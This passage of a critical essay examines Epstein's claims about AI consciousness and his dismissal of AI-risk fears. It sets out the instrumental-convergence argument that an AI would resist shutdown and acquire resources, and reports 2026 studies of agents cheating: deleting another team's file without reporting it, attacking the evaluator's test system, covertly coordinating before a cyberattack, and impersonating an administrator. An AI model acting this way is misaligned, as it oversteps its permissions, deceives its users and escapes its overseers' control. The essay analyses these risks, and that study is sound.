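On 9 November 2025, Epstein read out a paper by Claude Opus 4.1 at "Artificial Intelligence: Essence and Existence", an online conference organised by the mathematician and historian of science Evgeny Berkovich. *Dubito Ergo Sum* (Epstein and Claude, 2026) includes the paper, the conversation that led to it, and a preface by Epstein.

Claude calls itself "an ontological scandal", a being without body, place or continuity. It says it is writing an erotic poem in Osaka while proving a theorem in Oxford and consoling a divorced programmer in Detroit. A recent update gave it memory, which it compares to a jazz improvisation in which each note recalls similar notes, no matter when they sounded. It says it cannot count the words in its own text. It also describes something like a fear of death, because the next update might change it so much that the present "I" would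 be gone.

Claude's main argument is that its doubt is a sign of consciousness. It does not know whether its memories are real or whether the system invents them on demand. A philosophical zombie, it argues, would not doubt its memories, and so "I doubt, therefore I am." But Claude has just defined a zombie as a being that behaves exactly like a conscious human without having any inner experience. Conscious humans talk about their doubts, so a zombie would too, in the same words. By Claude's own definition, then, a text full of doubt cannot show that its author is conscious.

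Some of the other claims are about engineering and are easier to check. A language model computes each conversation separately, so the Claude that was writing the paper couldn't see conversations in Osaka or Detroit. It could have learned from its training texts that many copies of a chatbot run at once, and presented this fact as an experience. It does have trouble counting words, because models process text in fragments that often don't match whole words. But a model can also learn about this problem from texts about models.

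Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared such accounts with what happens inside the network in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers also found that it often picked a rhyme word before starting the line that would end with it. Claude tells Epstein's audience that it discovers its meaning only as the words appear, which seems to be wrong at least for rhymed verse.

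A later study by Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), is more favourable to Epstein. It tested Opus 4.1, the model that wrote his paper. Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a particular concept into the network and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, the model noticed and correctly named the concept about a fifth of the time, and false alarms were very rare. So the model has some access to its own states, though it is narrow and unreliable. The study did not test whether the model feels anything.

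Epstein does not look inside language models because, as he writes in the essay on natural stupidity, we judge human intelligence without dissecting brains, and reason is "as it manifests itself", in its texts and judgments. This is a sensible way to judge ability, since a good scene is good whatever produced it. But it works badly for judging experience, because people have written a great deal about longing and doubt, and a model trained on their writing can produce similar passages whether or not it feels anything.

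His questions make the problem worse. When he asked Claude whether it felt something like envy of human experience and a yearning for a body, he supplied the feeling that Claude then elaborated on in a poem about dreaming that it could weep.

The same doubt applies to the claim that Claude worked alone. Epstein writes in the preface that Claude chose the topic and wrote the paper without the slightest prompting, and he prints their conversation of 29 July 2025 "in full" as proof. In it, he invites Claude to a philosophy conference on AI, gives the title of his own paper on human and AI "co-intelligence", and asks whether Claude has ever presented a paper in its own name. Claude proposes its topic "given the context of our dialogue about consciousness", so an earlier dialogue had already led towards this topic. Claude also mistakes the title of Epstein's paper for the theme of the conference.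 Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August, a week after this conversation, so the model that chose the topic was probably not the model that wrote the paper.

This doesn't mean that Epstein dictated the text, and he may well have changed nothing in it, but models adapt to the people they talk to, as he knows. When he asked Claude about a deadline for moving money between bank accounts, it compared the deadline to Heidegger's "being-toward-death". Epstein says it did so because it knows his interests. An AI that adapts to him in this way could also present the tormented, paradoxical mind he hoped to meet. Epstein himself compares reason to a jazz improvisation in the essay on natural stupidity, so either of them may have borrowed the image from the other. The paper is therefore quite good evidence of what Epstein and the AI can write together, but weak evidence of what the AI is like inside.

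### Rozin's change of mind

Epstein's case has persuaded at least one philosopher, Rozin of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow. Rozin had published a critical article on the possibilities and limits of AI, *Can Artificial Intelligence Subordinate Humans?* (2024), and regarded AI as one more new technique, no more mysterious than the internet. He writes that he had to change his view after Epstein's lecture "Artificial Intelligence and the Human in Each Other's Mirrors". He now accepts Epstein's conclusion that AI surpasses human intelligence even in literary creation and philosophical imagination.

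He also supports this with a trial of his own. In 2008 he wrote a poem for his wife's birthday, in which he dreams that the two of them have died and a guardian angel pleads for them before God. He later published an account of how he composed it, from its central idea, which he found in the mystic Emanuel Swedenborg, to its imagery. He asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to comment on this account. Its response described the account as a brilliant illustration of his own theory of creativity and went through the stages one by one.

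Rozin was impressed, but he had come up with the stages himself. DeepSeek had mostly reorganised his explanation and praised him for it, which shows little more than that it could follow a difficult text. Asking it for a refutation, as Epstein later advised, would have been a better test.

Rozin's other questions are more valuable than his trial. He asks what it means for AI to surpass human intelligence when people invented the machines, train the networks and adjust their weights (the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another). He thinks AI surpasses a person who has no such network, but not the generations of philosophers, scientists and engineers whose work went into it. He suggests calling it "anthropotechnics", a technique through which their collective creativity acts.

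In 2009 Epstein would have agreed at once, since the relay from God to humans to machines depends on the machine being a human achievement. In the lecture, however, he remarked in passing that it was probably "not we" who built the neural computer, and in the 2026 essay he describes AI as an "Other" that stands beside us and may know more than all of us combined. Rozin defends the remark by arguing that AI grew out of a field of earlier inventions, so no one group can claim it, but those inventions were also human. The more Epstein treats AI as a separate partner, the less he can rely on his old reason for counting its successes as ours.

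## Why does he reject the fear of superhuman AI, and do his reasons hold?

If AI is a separate partner, people need to know whether it could harm them, as Koonin thought likely. Epstein rejects such fears in the second half of his January 2026 essay on natural stupidity. He treats them mainly as a prejudice he calls artiphobia, the fear and mistrust of AI as an alien mind.

At least one other writer has taken up the word. Leonid Ashkinazi (2025), a physics teacher and magazine editor in Moscow, used Epstein's definition as the epigraph to a conference paper, *The Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia*. He doesn't otherwise build on Epstein, and his 23 references include none of Epstein's works. Both men think that people project human vices onto machines that have no human past, but Ashkinazi argues this in his own way and concedes more to those who fear AI.

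### Is the fear a prejudice?

Epstein ranks artiphobia, the hatred of another kind of mind, with class and racial hatred. He calls it "hominism", or *liudizm* in Russian, from *liudi*, "people". The Russian word sounds like "Luddism", the movement of English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, and Epstein thinks the resemblance is not a coincidence.

The comparison with racism is weak. We can't judge from someone's race whether they are dangerous, but we may be able to learn a lot about whether a machine is dangerous from how engineers build and train it. For example, a passenger can distrust an autopilot because it is untested, without being prejudiced against autopilots.

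The charge of prejudice also fits Epstein's main targets badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Epstein calls "a kind of intellectual panic". In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors. They would consider it a betrayal to create machines that think and feel and then enslave them. They know the charge, and recount how Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

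### What the book claims

Epstein says that Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to cause extinction "inevitably", but he leaves out a condition. *AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, from the University of Texas programme Ethics Unwrapped, quotes their book's claim, which is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Laura Hiscott (2025), in her *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, likewise describes loss of control as the default outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence someday, after learning much more about how to do so safely.

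Epstein also says that they demand that AI obey human reason, be completely transparent and predictable and, in effect, lose its independence. He calls this a servant model of reason. But their main demand is that people stop research toward superintelligence. Soares argues for an international ban on it in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why building superintelligence means human extinction with Nate Soares* (2025). The book's supplement calls a tightly controlled future a bad outcome, and a future locked into present-day human values "outright dystopian".

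Epstein is right that the two authors distrust minds whose goals nobody understands. But he skips their central argument, that a machine could kill people without wishing them harm.

### Power without primates

Epstein first argues that the lust for power comes from biology. Over millions of years, animals that fought for food, territory and rank left more descendants, and humans inherited their drives. AI has no such ancestry, so people who imagine it as "some new Genghis Khan" with a horde of robots are projecting their own drives onto it.

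Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because their argument doesn't assume that an AI would lust for power. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement, they distinguish what an AI ultimately wants from what it needs along the way. Drivers have many destinations, they write, but almost all must stop for fuel. Suppose a very capable machine wanted only to write commentaries on Dostoevsky, as many and as good as possible. It couldn't write any if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. More computers and electricity would help it write more and better ones, so it would have a reason to acquire them. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival machine that might compete for those computers. Nobody would have to program these aims into it, and it would not have to hate anyone, since the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe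 is "not malice, but indifference".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the two claims behind this reasoning. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the second is that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. Together, these claims counter Epstein's biological argument, because a mind can acquire reasons to seek power in ways other than evolution.

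They don't prove that a superintelligence would act on those reasons. A treasurer has a reason to embezzle but usually doesn't, because she cares about other things too. The argument is strongest for a system that pursues an open-ended goal very consistently, which language models may not do. David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines several attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents would seek power, and questions how much they show about a real threat to humanity. A December 2025 review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also found the book's thesis unproven. According to the review, the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system arrives.

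Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superhuman AI could care deeply about people, but they think current methods are unlikely to produce one that does. The dispute is therefore about how an AI gets its goals, and the fact that AI has no primate ancestors doesn't settle that.

Ashkinazi attributes the human wish to live to natural selection, since creatures without that wish died out. He notes that programs go through something similar because people keep the ones that work well. He imagines programs that vary at random, charge people for their services, and spend the money on improving and copying themselves. Such programs could develop a wish to survive without any biology.

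### Are wiser minds more peaceful?

Epstein's second argument is that people of the greatest intellect have little interest in power. Einstein did not try to rule the world and Turing did not want to enslave humanity, so Epstein thinks it is better to picture AI as a Kant or a Goethe than as a Stalin or a Hitler.

Epstein picks his sages from people already famous for wisdom, yet even one of these counterexamples, Einstein, fits the pattern that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to speed up nuclear research and secure a supply of uranium. He had no wish to dominate anyone, but he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and this gave him a reason to help his own side acquire a dangerous resource.

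Epstein had also argued against himself five months earlier, in *Intellect vs. Reason* (August 2025), an essay about politics that mentions no machines. It borrows a distinction from Kant and Hegel between two forms of rationality. Intellect (in German, *Verstand*) analyses, classifies and finds the best means to a fixed goal. Reason (*Vernunft*) joins what Intellect has separated, tolerates contradiction and knows its own limits. Epstein blames Intellect for the rigid doctrines of Marx and Lenin, and for today's identity politics, which he sees as their successor. Whatever one thinks of the politics, he explains well how a brilliant mind can do harm. He writes that Intellect can serve opposite ideologies with equal zeal, and that "the most dangerous mind is not the ignorant one" but a highly literate Intellect that has turned away from Reason.

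Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals vary independently is very close to this account of Intellect. The 2025 essay nearly describes the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which is excellent at finding means and has no doubts about its ends. In January 2026, Epstein made AI the analytical hemisphere of his joint mind, and by his own definitions that hemisphere is the side of Intellect. He could reply that AI also has Reason, since he credits it with reconciling opposites. But then his picture of the hemispheres is wrong, and he still needs a way to distinguish a machine that has Reason from one that only writes as if it did.

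### Apples, ideas and machine time

His third argument is economic. Two people can share an idea and each have all of it, unlike an apple, which they must divide. Twentieth-century states fought over land and oil, which one side could gain only if another lost. Epstein calls this geopolitics and wants to replace it with "noopolitics" (from the Greek *nous*, "mind"). He expects AI to help with the change because it already works with ideas and does not claim territory.

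Epstein is right that ideas can multiply when people share them, but minds also need physical resources. An AI needs land, electricity and chips, and two systems cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. Even the terabytes over which he wants people to cooperate take up space on somebody's hardware. Some ideas, such as a password or a plan of attack, are also more useful to their owner when nobody else has them, and sharing a recipe for a deadly virus increases the danger as more people learn it.

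Ashkinazi sees the difficulty, writing that danger arises wherever there is a shared resource and that people and programs share machine time. At worst, he expects programs absorbed in their own affairs to stop serving people. He hopes that their ability to resist will grow slowly enough for people to adapt, as parents do with children. If it grows quickly, he takes comfort that humans create nature reserves, and adds that a reserve for people might even have internet access. The joke recalls Epstein's "anthropoparks" of 2009. But reserves exist because people took most of the land, so they show that a powerful species may spare part of what it could take while taking the rest.

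### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Epstein's fourth argument is that intelligence is unpredictable by nature. He writes that demanding complete predictability of AI is like demanding that Mozart write only scales or that Einstein produce only multiplication tables. His technical example is "temperature", a setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely word. The text is stereotyped at zero and becomes delirious at high values, and he finds creative freedom somewhere in between. A model asked what a cat does might answer at a low temperature that it sleeps, and at a higher one that it plays chess.

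This argument confuses unpredictable style with unpredictable conduct. Mozart's patrons couldn't predict the notes of his next concerto, but they could trust him not to hurt anyone. Safe AI requires predictable conduct, which is compatible with writing surprising poems. Raising a model's temperature can also make its actions more erratic, but errors such as deleting the wrong file don't make it more creative.

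Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between predicting an AI's actions and predicting their outcome in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Someone who plays against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. They argue that a smarter AI would likewise be harder to follow step by step and more certain to reach whatever it was aiming at.

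The example may not apply to language models, because Stockfish's programmers gave it one fixed aim and a language model may have no aim that steady. Even so, it shows that smarter systems aren't always more unpredictable. Epstein's own position is harder to defend, because he writes that no one can predict the outcome of AI's evolution and then predicts that it will be peaceful. If AI is that unpredictable, people have no more reason to trust it, as he does, than to fear it.

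### The cunning of reason

Epstein bases his confidence partly on a philosophy of history. Hegel thought that Reason reaches its goals in history indirectly, through people who pursue their own passions and interests, and called this the "cunning of reason". Epstein sees AI as its latest form. Language models came to prominence in the early 2020s, when the pandemic had cut people off from one another and aggressive geopolitics had returned. He says the coincidence was "not accidental". In his view, natural reason was failing, so Reason found another body. He also sees a hint of AI's ability to unite people in its Russian abbreviation, ИИ, which can be read in Russian as "and-and".

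The timing has a simpler explanation. Researchers at Google published the network design behind today's language models in 2017, before the pandemic, and companies then spent several years making the models larger. Hegel is also a strange source of comfort, because he called history a slaughter-bench for the happiness of peoples and thought that Reason achieves its purposes while the individuals it uses suffer. That kind of cunning might preserve reason in machines and let people perish. Nothing in Hegel's idea guarantees that the new force will save human reason "from itself", as Epstein's title says it will.

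### The golden rule in the code

Epstein's boldest claim is that AI is born with a moral rule "in its code": do not do to others what you would not want done to yourself. Humans took thousands of years to learn this rule, he writes, and few have managed it. He says engineers did not put it into AI and that it follows from "the very architecture of collective reason", which presupposes cooperation.

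This claim can be tested, unlike the rest of his case. If learning from humanity's collective writing were enough to give a model the golden rule, models that learned from much the same writing should behave about equally well. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing relevant results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) cheat during ordinary work. It covers 20 models and averages each model's result over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so the rates differ widely even among one company's models.

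Hamza Faisal (2026) describes one of the failures in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported something similar in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, where the rules limit what the model may attack. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to break into AISI's own testing system. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so a model can evidently know a rule and not follow it. When AISI asked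 them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. This counts against Epstein's hope that greater reason brings better conduct. It also doesn't support the simple fear that greater reason brings worse conduct, though AISI warns that the same rate of cheating could do more damage in a more capable model. AISI concludes that developers' training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. Good conduct therefore seems to depend on work that Epstein considers unnecessary.

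Gray Swan's results fit this. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. If good values came with the architecture, the company that trained a model should matter little.

Cooperation between machines is not reassuring in itself. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. The catalogue includes only failures, so it cannot show how common they are.

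Epstein's complaint about projection has some force here. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, and it allows that some models may have misunderstood the rules. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls talk of rogue agents an unhelpful way of treating software as human. The incidents still worry him, including one in which agents posed as a website's administrator by replacing a Latin letter in his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. People can reject the image of AI as a villain and still want to prevent such impersonation.

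None of this evidence shows that a superhuman AI would seize power. An agent that deletes a colleague's file is taking a shortcut, and the systems in these tests are not the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A rate of 0.8 per cent is encouraging for people who use such agents today, but it does not settle what a superhuman AI would do. Soares has argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI's good behaviour in training does not show how a smarter one would behave. A system that behaves well because it cannot yet gain by doing otherwise could get the same score as one that cares about people.

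### What is left for the humanities?

The golden-rule claim also conflicts with Epstein's older programme to give the humanities a practical task. If AI acquires the best of human ethics without anyone's help, humanists have nothing to teach it. They could still write manifestos and study handwriting, but they would have no part in forming the new minds that Epstein considers important.

The 2026 evidence supports his programme better than his own essay does. If training shapes conduct, somebody has to decide what counts as good conduct and how a machine should act when its instructions are ambiguous. Epstein's 2012 warning about programmers who do philosophy by accident applies at least as well to companies that train language models, but he doesn't repeat it in 2026.

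Ashkinazi accepts that this work is necessary. He points out that people can learn an ethic that prescribes mass murder, and that an AI could probably learn one in the same way. He mentions Stanisław Lem's story "Ananke", in which a ship's computer takes on the obsessive habits of the man who trained it. As a safeguard, he suggests giving AI a basic criterion that counts the victims of any plan against it, over about two generations, so that the AI will not sacrifice the living to some future paradise.

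The proposal is humane, but a machine that counted only victims would have a reason to lock everyone in their homes. Ashkinazi should have noticed this flaw, because he raises the same possibility earlier in the paper. There he makes fun of a critic who imagined a driverless car that locks its owner in to keep him away from a dangerous demonstration, and he asks why not lock everyone in their homes if safety is all that matters.
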